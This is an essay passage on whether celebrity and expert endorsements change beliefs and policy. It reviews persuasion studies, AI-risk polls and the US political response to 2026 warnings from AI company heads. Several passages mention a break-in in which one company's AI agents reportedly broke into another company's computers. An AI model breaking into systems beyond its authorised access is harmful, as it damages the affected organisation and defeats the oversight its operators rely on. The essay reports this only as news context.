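A famous supporter can affect what people notice, believe and do. Suppose a fan of will.i.am learns that he signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. She may read about the statement, decide that AI is more dangerous than she thought, and write to her representative. But she might also read about it and remain unconvinced, or write to her representative because she admires will.i.am, without changing her mind about AI.

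The *endorsement effect* is the change in an audience's belief that results from who backs a message, with its content held fixed:

endorsement effect = average belief after the message with the endorser's name − average belief after the same message without it

To measure whether an endorsement changes beliefs, researchers have to decide at random who sees it, or find natural variation that works almost as well. Comparing fans with everyone else will not reveal the effect, because people who follow Stephen Fry may differ from other people in age, education and politics.

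### Oprah Winfrey and Barack Obama

In May 2007 the talk show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama, who was competing with Hillary Clinton for the Democratic presidential nomination. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, estimated that the endorsement won him about a million votes, more than the gap between the two candidates in the contests they studied.

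Voters weren't randomly assigned to hear from Winfrey, so the two economists compared counties by how much influence she had there. They measured this by subscriptions to her magazine and, separately, by sales of the books she recommended. After adjusting for factors such as race, gender and income, they found that in states that held primaries, Obama's vote share was 0.34 percentage points higher where the magazine's circulation was 10% higher. Turnout was also slightly higher.

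Several checks make it likely that Winfrey's endorsement had a real effect, and that her readers did not simply prefer Obama already. Her magazine's circulation did not predict his vote in a 2004 Illinois primary, before she had endorsed him, or the Democratic vote in three rounds of Senate elections. The circulation of magazines with similar readers did not predict support for him. After the endorsement, donations to Obama rose more in counties where Winfrey's magazine sold well. The estimate of a million votes is much less certain, because it comes from differences between counties and not from tracking individual voters.

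Winfrey was also an exceptional endorser. When she chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club in 2004, sales rose from about 12,000 copies in the previous three months to 643,000 in the next three. She had never backed a candidate before, so voters had little reason to see her as partisan. Garthwaite and Moore say that if any celebrity's endorsement has a measurable influence, hers is likely to. A 2010 North Carolina State University report, cited by KQED, found that endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates.

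Asking people whether an endorsement would sway them is a poor substitute for this kind of study. In a 2007 Pew Research Center poll, 69% said Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their own vote, but 60% thought it would help Obama.

Votes do not show what Winfrey's fans came to believe. Some may have decided Obama would make a good president because she said so, while others may have started paying attention to him because of her and then made up their own minds.

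### Vaccination messages in Indonesia

An experiment on Twitter comes closer to separating these effects. For *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (2023), Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities and nine organisations, which together had more than 11 million followers. In 2015 and 2016, the celebrities and organisations let the researchers post messages promoting vaccination from their accounts. The researchers drew the messages at random from 550 approved by the Ministry of Health. They also recruited 1,032 ordinary people, mostly university students, to post messages from the same list.

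Celebrities reach more people than students do, so the researchers needed to separate the effect of fame from the effect of reach. They used the fact that Twitter, at the time, showed someone who received a retweet only who wrote the message and who had passed it on to them. If a singer posts a message and her fan Budi retweets it to his friend Sari, Sari sees the singer's name. If a student posts the message instead, the singer retweets it, and Budi retweets it again, the message still reaches Sari through the singer, but Sari sees only the student's name and Budi's.

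Twitter users who saw a retweeted message liked or retweeted it 72% more often when they could see that a celebrity had written it. The people who passed the messages on might have been choosier about those written by students, but the result was similar when the retweets came from participants whose retweeting the researchers controlled.

When a celebrity posted a message as her own, her direct followers were three times as likely to like or retweet it as when she passed on a student's message, even though they knew she was involved in both cases. The researchers concluded that at least two-thirds of the celebrity effect came from celebrities speaking in their own voice. Citing a medical source made a message 27% less likely to be retweeted, perhaps because a message with a source seems less like news.

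Likes and retweets measure attention. To test for effects on belief and action, the researchers randomly assigned some of the celebrities to post before a telephone survey of their followers and the others to post after it. The number of messages a respondent could have seen before the call was therefore random. J-PAL's *Celebrity Twitter endorsement for an immunization public health campaign in Indonesia* reports 2,441 respondents.

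| Outcome | Difference for people exposed to about 15 more messages |
|---|---|
| Knew the campaign's hashtag | 21% more likely |
| Had heard about vaccination through Twitter | 9% more likely |
| Knew that the vaccines came from Indonesia | 4% more likely |
| Knew three other facts about vaccination | No increase |
| Knew about their neighbours' recent vaccinations | 5% more likely |
| Had vaccinated their own family | No effect found, but a large one remains possible |

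These are relative changes. About 58% of respondents knew that the vaccines came from Indonesia, so a 4% increase is only about two percentage points. The vaccines' origin matters to Muslims because they know domestic vaccines to be halal. People who had seen more of the campaign reported more vaccinations among their neighbours, friends and relatives, but the researchers call the evidence from the telephone survey suggestive.

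The survey also does not separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of the message itself. It compares people who saw more messages with people who saw fewer, and they might have learned just as much from reading the same messages from a stranger. So the experiment is strong evidence that fame helps a message spread, but much weaker evidence that it makes people believe the message.

### Why some endorsements work better

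An endorsement seems to count for more when people do not expect it. Garthwaite and Moore describe a study in which newspapers' endorsements swayed readers when they departed from the paper's usual line. Readers are sensible to respond this way, for the same reason that a statement against interest is more credible than a sales pitch. By this logic, conservatives who expected Steve Bannon to oppose restrictions on business should be more impressed by his signature on the 2025 statement than by one more professor's.

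An endorsement can backfire, depending on who gives it. In a field experiment in Pennsylvania, also described by Garthwaite and Moore, researchers told voters that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates for the state legislature. The news reduced the candidates' support among Republicans.

The amount of effort an endorser asks for probably matters as well. A retweet takes a second, and most of the people who followed Winfrey's advice were choosing between two Democrats in an election where they might have voted anyway. Vaccinating a child takes more effort because it means a trip to a clinic. Similarly, a famous person who asks the public to worry about AI is asking for less than one who asks them to write to a legislator or give up a useful product.

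The Indonesian experiment also suggests that signing an open letter is a weak way to use fame, because the signer is passing on somebody else's words. Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation were in their authors' own words, so people may have been more inclined to share them. If the experiment's result about sources also holds for AI, a warning that shows readers where its claims come from will be easier to check but will reach fewer people.

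### Attention to AI risk

People who campaign about AI have learned that they can buy attention. ControlAI, a group that warns about superintelligence, received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration on YouTube brought in 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Much of that difference probably comes from the audiences that popular creators already have, and view counts do not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

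Warnings signed by famous people have not always made the public curious about AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* and the open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. People can believe a warning without searching for more, so search data is better evidence of interest than of belief.

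### What happens when people read a warning

Warnings about AI can change beliefs, at least for a short time. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines, some about catastrophic risks from AI and others about its immediate harms, such as bias. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

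These experiments are good evidence that talk of extinction does not distract ordinary readers, contrary to Bender's complaint. They do not show whether it distracts newspapers, which have limited space, or parliaments, which have limited time. The experiments also varied what the headlines said, so they cannot show how much a famous name would have added.

Longer texts can shift opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views of it, and found little or no effect. But they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about severe risks from AI, partly to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all.

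After reading the excerpts, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not, a ratio called the *Bayes factor*. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. But the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though that is the most prominent danger in recent warnings.

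The result on safety testing is weaker than it appears. People answered different questions about testing before and after they read, so some of the change could come from the questions. The researchers also compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers, so they can't rule out that some guessed what the study was about and answered accordingly.

How a writer presents a risk can matter as much as how large it is. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours project by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about a single victim raised it more than stories that gave statistics about the same danger, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Vividness is a poor reason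 to worry more, since one victim's story is weaker evidence of a problem's size than statistics are.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Existential risk may have done poorly partly because extinction is hard to make vivid.

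These scores are relative, so one of the six themes would have come last even if all of them had persuaded people. Participants judged which messages seemed compelling, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds or acted differently afterwards. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, so better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher. Trippenbach and his colleagues want to find messages that mobilise the public, and their result is useful for that, but it does not conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that a headline about catastrophe can raise concern about catastrophe.

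### Does it matter who delivers the message?

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and the messenger. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet about how AI helps or harms the environment, and the fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the table shows how far the other groups differed from it.

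| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

In the study, the content of the message made a large difference. Who delivered it mattered for only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With so many outcomes, that single result could easily be luck.

The negative message was only about energy and emissions, but it also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general. Reading either message made people rate themselves as less well informed about the subject, whereas an hour about extinction at the Harvard event made newcomers more confident.

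Hinton's name could still affect what people believe. The news versions reported on scientists' work, so readers in every group could assume that a scientist stood behind the claim, and none of the messengers was famous. Energy use is also much more familiar than an AI takeover, so readers may have felt able to judge the message for themselves. People have more reason to go by who is making a claim when they cannot judge it themselves.

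In his survey of AI experts, Field randomly assigned warnings by three well-known people: Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Each text also made a different argument, so even a clear preference for Russell's could have been due to his argument rather than his reputation.

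In the summer of 2026, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because three company heads, Musk, Altman and Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. A few weeks later, the firm replaced the three names with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the new version had a "sizable persuasive effect".

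Incidents may persuade people better than famous names, but these two rounds are not enough to show it. They took place weeks apart, and in between people learned much more about the break-in from the news. Engagious had also rewritten its messages. A fair comparison would have shown both versions to similar people in the same week, along with a third version containing both the names and the incident.

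No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI takeover or extinction while randomly varying who endorses it. This is a serious gap, because campaigners put so much effort into collecting famous signatures. Researchers could fill it with a simple design, attributing one paragraph to nobody, to Hinton, to Amodei or to Prince Harry, with the permission of all three. They could ask participants what they believe immediately and again a month later, then offer them an easy way to contact their representative. A matching set of reassurances, with LeCun as one of the endorsers, would show whether famous people are as effective at reassuring the public as they are at warning it.

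It would have to be large, however. Suppose that half of those who read the unsigned paragraph think AI could escape human control, and that Hinton's name raises this to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, each group would need about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400

people, or some 17,400 for the four groups. Three percentage points sounds small, but it would be about eight million American adults. An experiment with a few hundred people in each group could easily miss it.

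### The Harvard audience

Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 is the best-documented case of a well-known campaigner arguing to a live audience that AI poses an extinction risk. Kestin and Soares report that 29 people raised their estimates of the risk, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers to the subject became more worried, while the only self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them.

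The greatest weakness of this evidence is that the audience was self-selected. Before Soares spoke, 93% of participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who go to hear a speaker are probably more willing to believe him than other people are, so the same talk might have had little effect on a random sample of the public, or even annoyed them.

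About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both survey questionnaires, and another 40 filled in only the first. If some of those 40 left early because they were unimpressed, the results from the other 89 would make the whole audience seem easier to persuade than it was.

The difference between newcomers and experts is also shakier than it seems. People described how much they already knew only *after* the event. Someone whose mind Soares had just changed may have felt that she had known little before, and someone who heard nothing new may have felt like an expert. And only two experts changed their estimates. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance that both would move down is

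0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

or one in four, so this could easily be a coincidence.

Participants chose from seven ranges, some 20 percentage points wide, so a small change of mind could look like a large one. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously. Nobody checked later whether the change lasted. The survey does show that a talk can change some willing listeners' minds within an hour. But no second audience heard the same case from an unknown speaker, so the survey can't show how much Soares's reputation contributed.

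### Polls after the September warnings

In September 2026, a far larger audience heard warnings from Coxon, Amodei, Altman and Musk within a few days, and pollsters soon asked Americans what they thought. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026; Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). In the full sample, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Only 26% thought that AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt.

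Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. These groups must overlap a great deal. Since

73 + 74 − 100 = 47

at least 47% of Americans were both worried about human survival and distrustful of the people who run AI companies.

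Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but people can agree with a claim without taking the speaker's word for it. Someone who gives Altman's opinion no weight can still be alarmed by the news that his company's agents broke into another company's computers. Distrust can even be a reason for concern, since careless or greedy developers of a dangerous technology are likely to cause more accidents than careful ones. And someone who calls a warning a marketing stunt may still believe it, because a company can advertise with something true.

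Some people may also have been thinking of a different danger from the one Amodei described. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents harming it on their own. Someone who fears what a dictator or terrorist could do with AI may worry about human survival without accepting the company heads' warnings about losing control of it.

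None of this shows that the September warnings caused the concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the Politico result as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", which is accurate about the timing but isn't evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind. Politico published its poll only four days after Amodei's essay appeared. Many respondents may have held the same opinion for years, and a single poll cannot show how many.

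Comparing a new poll with an old one that asked a different question is also risky. Even polls with the same wording can produce different results. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, while another poll that year found 70% support among voters. The choice of answers offered can also have a large effect. In September 2026, 48% told Politico that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. When Quinnipiac offered four options later that month, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

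Polls that repeat the same question are more informative. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March despite the break-in and the warnings in between. So the warnings do not seem to have turned more people against AI in general. They could still have made people more afraid of extinction, because someone can find a chatbot useful every day and also fear what later systems might do.

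Over a longer period, from 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of open letters and interviews, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference. Liberals may trust the people giving the warnings more than conservatives do, as the first Engagious test suggests. Or they may have become suspicious of AI companies for political reasons and would have grown more worried even without the warnings.

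Even a sharp rise in public concern between August and October would not have shown that the warnings caused it. The Hugging Face break-in frightened some members of the public directly, and it was also one of Amodei's reasons for writing his essay. If an incident both alarms the public and prompts famous people to issue warnings, concern and warnings will increase together even if nobody listens to the warnings.

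Campaigners could test whether celebrity warnings about AI change people's beliefs by copying the Indonesian design. A group with forty willing celebrities could randomly choose twenty to speak about AI in the first month and ask the others to wait until the second. It could then survey both sets of followers before the second month begins. The two sets would have been exposed to the same news but would differ, by chance, in whether someone they admire had warned them about AI.

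## Do warnings change what officials and legislators do?

Public concern about AI does not by itself change the law. In the United States, a new law needs majorities in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, so a warning that convinces a few hundred people in Washington could do more to change the law than one that convinces millions elsewhere.

A warning *puts a subject on the agenda* if it leads officials to spend time on that subject, for example by holding hearings or drafting bills. It *changes a vote* if it leads a legislator to support a measure she would otherwise have opposed, or the reverse. Officials can discuss a subject for months without any of them changing sides.

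### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that put the same questions to random samples of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. 524 officials completed the first survey, in spring 2022, and 504 completed the second, in May and June 2023.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
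|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is too large to be sampling error, since two samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about 6 points by chance. But officials' support did not rise significantly for any particular policy, such as rules to make sure AI systems are safe and fair. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so the survey could have missed a modest change.

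Opinions about AI's specific effects are harder to interpret. In the main analysis, which counted "don't know" as a neutral answer, none shifted significantly. When the researchers instead estimated what the undecided officials would have said, officials in 2023 were more pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy, democracy and misinformation.

The survey cannot show how much of this was due to warnings. Different officials answered each time, so nobody knows whether any individual changed their mind. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and an official who had tried it might have wanted regulation without hearing Hinton's warnings. Some of the 2023 group probably answered before the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared at the end of May. The 17 specific effects that officials rated did not include extinction or loss of control, so they may have wanted regulation because of surveillance,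 which 83% expected AI to increase.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from everything else in the news. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran one with a nonpartisan think tank (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). They emailed about 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI, randomly choosing which of six versions each would receive.

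Some versions of the email told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical competition or ethics.

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, a legislator counted as engaged if someone clicked through to the further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. Ethical and economic messages also did equally well, regardless of party.

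These are relative increases. If three in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring that to about four. Aides may have done some of the clicking, and a legislator can attend a webinar without having decided how to act. The experiment is therefore good evidence about getting an issue onto the agenda but no evidence about votes. It also provides little evidence about the effect of a sender's fame, because every email came from the same think tank.

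Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislatures in states with less AI policy experience. Schiff and Schiff point out that this creates a dilemma, since the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

Stories seem to catch lawmakers' attention on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials. Researchers emailed fact sheets about substance use, with or without a personal story, to federal and state policymakers who already championed the issue.

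### From attention to commitment

Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on whether a scientist's authority makes officials more likely to act on climate policy. They invited local politicians in six Western countries to a webinar on climate solutions and varied the invitation. More politicians showed interest when the invitation came from a climate scientist or stressed short-term results, but neither version led to more policy commitments. The United States was the only country where officials responded negatively to the scientists.

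That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a laureate's warning will win votes in Congress. It may not fully apply to AI, because American politicians have fought over climate science for decades. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar effects from AI, although they disagreed about what to do.

Pereira and colleagues also told some politicians what their constituents thought about climate policy, which made those politicians more likely to follow public preferences. A warning might therefore influence officials most by alarming their voters.

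Expert information may have more effect when it concerns a decision a legislator is about to make. Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he explains that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator. He could then compare legislators' positions in about 300 cases where he had briefed them on a bill with their positions in about 900 where he had not. Positions on bills are much closer to votes than clicks are.

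The interview presents this research as grounds for optimism about lawmakers, who also take cues from informed colleagues, so an official who has never read a paper on AI may follow a colleague who has. But Zelizer's legislators heard about a specific bill, in person, from someone working for their own colleagues, and an open letter about extinction has none of these advantages.

Timing probably matters too, because once parties have taken sides, a legislator may have to defy her party to follow an expert. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) looks for lessons on cross-party cooperation in the years 2019 to 2022, when American states considered more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithmic tools.

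None of these experiments gave officials and ordinary citizens the same evidence, so they give no reason to think officials weigh it better than the public does. Any advantage officials have probably comes from the help available to them, since they can ask staff to check a claim and some have colleagues who know the subject. But they responded to stories as readily as to facts, and just over half of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

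### Washington's response to the September warnings

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown was an unusually strong test of whether warnings change what officials and legislators do, because it came from the people who would have to obey any new rules. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

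Reporters asked President Trump about it the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted the need for some regulation, without saying what kind, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He did not want to give up the American lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump's argument about China is an objection to the policy, and someone who fully accepted Amodei's forecast could still make it. His claim that the dangers "won't happen" contradicts the forecast, but he gave no reason for it beyond suggesting that winning would help deal with the risks.

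David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, instead challenged the company heads, telling them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. This is a fair test of a company's sincerity if it could slow down without losing its position, but less fair if it expects rivals to overtake it, which is why Amodei wanted common limits.

House leaders of both parties gave AI safety attention but proposed no concrete steps. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, called it a "top priority" and wanted one big meeting with the industry, but he also warned against panic and against losing ground to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action now" to slow AI development.

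Shared concern about AI's dangers did not produce agreement on a bill. Senators on the Commerce Committee were already negotiating one when the warnings came. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the negotiations, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the negotiations would let the industry police itself. A senator could therefore agree with all of Amodei's essay and still vote against the bill.

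Among other senators, John Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but none of these proposals had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

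Senators had little time to act before the congressional elections in early November. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Another explanation, from Wilkins (2026) in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, is that politicians in both parties feared the industry's campaign spending. That fear would give even legislators who found the warnings convincing a reason not to act.

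The White House acted on the same day news of the stalled talks broke. Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Company leaders also signed an accord, which Leong (2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

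A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### What had changed by December

The administration then took a firmer position than the voluntary accord suggested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also says the administration now, in effect, requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

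| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | What it means for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on the term "Super Intelligence" | Signed | The new name adds no safety duty |
| Industry accord | Signed | Voluntary |
| External safety auditors | Deadline of 31 December | Leading developers must hire them |
| Approval before release | The administration's approach, in effect | Officials can hold up a model, but Congress has not written this into law |
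| Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley–Blumenthal proposals | Not passed | No legal effect |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed, the first only as a discussion draft | No legal effect yet, but each would let the government block dangerous models |

The newest bills are far more specific than the September statements. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve. Both ideas resemble Amodei's proposals, although he wanted companies to agree on the limits. The act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

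So AI safety was firmly on the agenda by December. There is much less evidence that the warnings changed votes, partly because Congress had held so few. Some legislators may have changed their minds even though no new law passed. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, so warnings could have raised support for a bill from 35 senators to 50 without changing the law.

A president can direct his officials without waiting for Congress, which may be why the practical changes came from the White House. In less than three months, Trump went from dismissing the dangers to overseeing something close to a licensing system. The warnings may have contributed, since Johnson called for a meeting with the industry the day after Amodei's essay and Trump held one later that month. But Trump also had the Hugging Face break-in and an election to consider, and an intelligence chief might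 want to inspect powerful models for national security reasons, whatever he thought of Amodei's forecast.

The November elections make the effect of the warnings even harder to isolate. Democrats will control Congress from January, so a bill could pass because different people are voting, even if no legislator has changed their mind. Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*). But the issue may not have helped his side, since about four in ten Americans told pollsters in September that they trusted neither party on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

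The most informative people to watch in 2027 will be returning members of Congress who publicly opposed federal AI rules before September 2026. If many of them vote for a bill like the SAFE AI Act, researchers could ask what changed their minds and check whether they shifted before or after their voters and party leaders.

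## What goes wrong when credibility comes from fame?

President Trump answered questions about Amodei's essay the day after it appeared. An unknown researcher could have published the same argument and never heard from anyone in Washington. In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power*, Archer, Cawston and colleagues (2020) call this kind of advantage *epistemic power*. People have more of it the more they can influence what others think, believe and know, and the more they can raise or lower other speakers' influence. Teachers have considerable epistemic power over their pupils, and competent teachers deserve it. Archer and colleagues worry that fame can give celebrities the same power without the competence.

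"Celebrities" here means people who attract a lot of attention on subjects unrelated to their work or expertise. Prince Harry fits that description when he signs a statement on superintelligence. Hinton fits it only in part, because he has a strong claim to be heard on neural networks but a much weaker one on how governments should contain AI.

### Power over belief

Some people trust celebrities more than the celebrities' knowledge warrants. In one survey about vaccine safety, 24% of parents placed some trust in what celebrities said, and 2% placed a lot. Attention can also spread a person's ideas without making that person more trusted. Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, got his manifesto against technology published by threatening to keep bombing until a major newspaper printed it. Probably few people trusted him more afterward, but readers inclined to agree with him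 could find his ideas. Celebrities can also draw attention to other people's claims. In 2016 the actor Robert De Niro urged a television audience to watch *Vaxxed*, an anti-vaccination film that would have reached far fewer people without him.

Archer and colleagues think this power weakens democracy. The public can think about only a few issues at a time, so a celebrity's cause may push another off the agenda without anyone having argued against it. Endorsements are also subject to few checks, and a scientist who rebuts a celebrity gives the celebrity more publicity. Finally, some philosophers defend democracy on the grounds that it tends to find the truth. That defence is weaker if people with no relevant knowledge have a lot of influence.

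Their argument is weakest in one of their own examples. The activist Tarana Burke was using the phrase "me too" about sexual assault in 2007, but it became famous only about ten years later, when film stars such as Alyssa Milano took it up. Archer and colleagues welcome the result but object that it took celebrities to achieve it. An ideal democracy would not have needed them, but without them Burke would probably have been ignored for years longer. Archer and colleagues accept that celebrity power sometimes does good, and they do not claim that it is a bigger problem than inequality of wealth or education.

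Fame attracts attention in the AI debate. Hinton and Bengio both signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but at least two news reports put Prince Harry and Meghan in the headline instead.

### Do people copy whoever is successful?

*Prestige bias* is a tendency to copy people whom others look up to, even outside the field of their success. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that it evolved because it saves effort. A young hunter wants to learn from the best hunter in the group, but judging skill directly is slow because even the best can go for long periods without a large kill. It is quicker to see whom everyone else watches and defers to. The novice cannot tell which of that person's habits bring success, so he copies many of them, sometimes including irrelevant ones such as a haircut. On this account, people make the same kind of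 mistake when they adopt a Nobel laureate's views on politics.

Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, doubts that prestige bias explains much. She points out that researchers use "prestige" to mean different things. In theory, prestige belongs to skilled people whom others respect, but in some experiments it means only that something has received attention. In one, people designed arrowheads on a computer and could see how long four others had supposedly spent examining each rival design. They preferred designs that had received more attention, but they never saw the designers or anyone deferring to them. When other researchers attributed quotations to either famous or unknown authors, people showed no significant preference for quotations attributed to famous authors.

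People also copy more selectively than the theory implies. Many admired the physicist Stephen Hawking without wanting to imitate him, and fans who copy Kylie Jenner's make-up do not copy her business practices. Chellappoo thinks ordinary reasoning explains such choices at least as well as a special instinct does. She imagines a pregnant woman who gives up brie after consulting her mother, her doctor and the health service's website, all sources she has reason to trust.

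Some evidence conflicts with Chellappoo's view. One study found that children were more likely to copy pointless actions when a high-status person performed them, though a later study found no difference.

The dispute matters for AI because an automatic bias would be hard to correct. If someone trusts Hinton on government policy because she thinks his Nobel Prize covers it, telling her what the prize was for might change her mind. If she is copying him by instinct, that information probably won't help. Chellappoo's criticism gives some reason to hope that people are reasoning rather than copying, but it does not show that they judge famous speakers well, because reasoning from a false idea of what a prize certifies still leads to mistakes.

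### A few voices crowd out the rest

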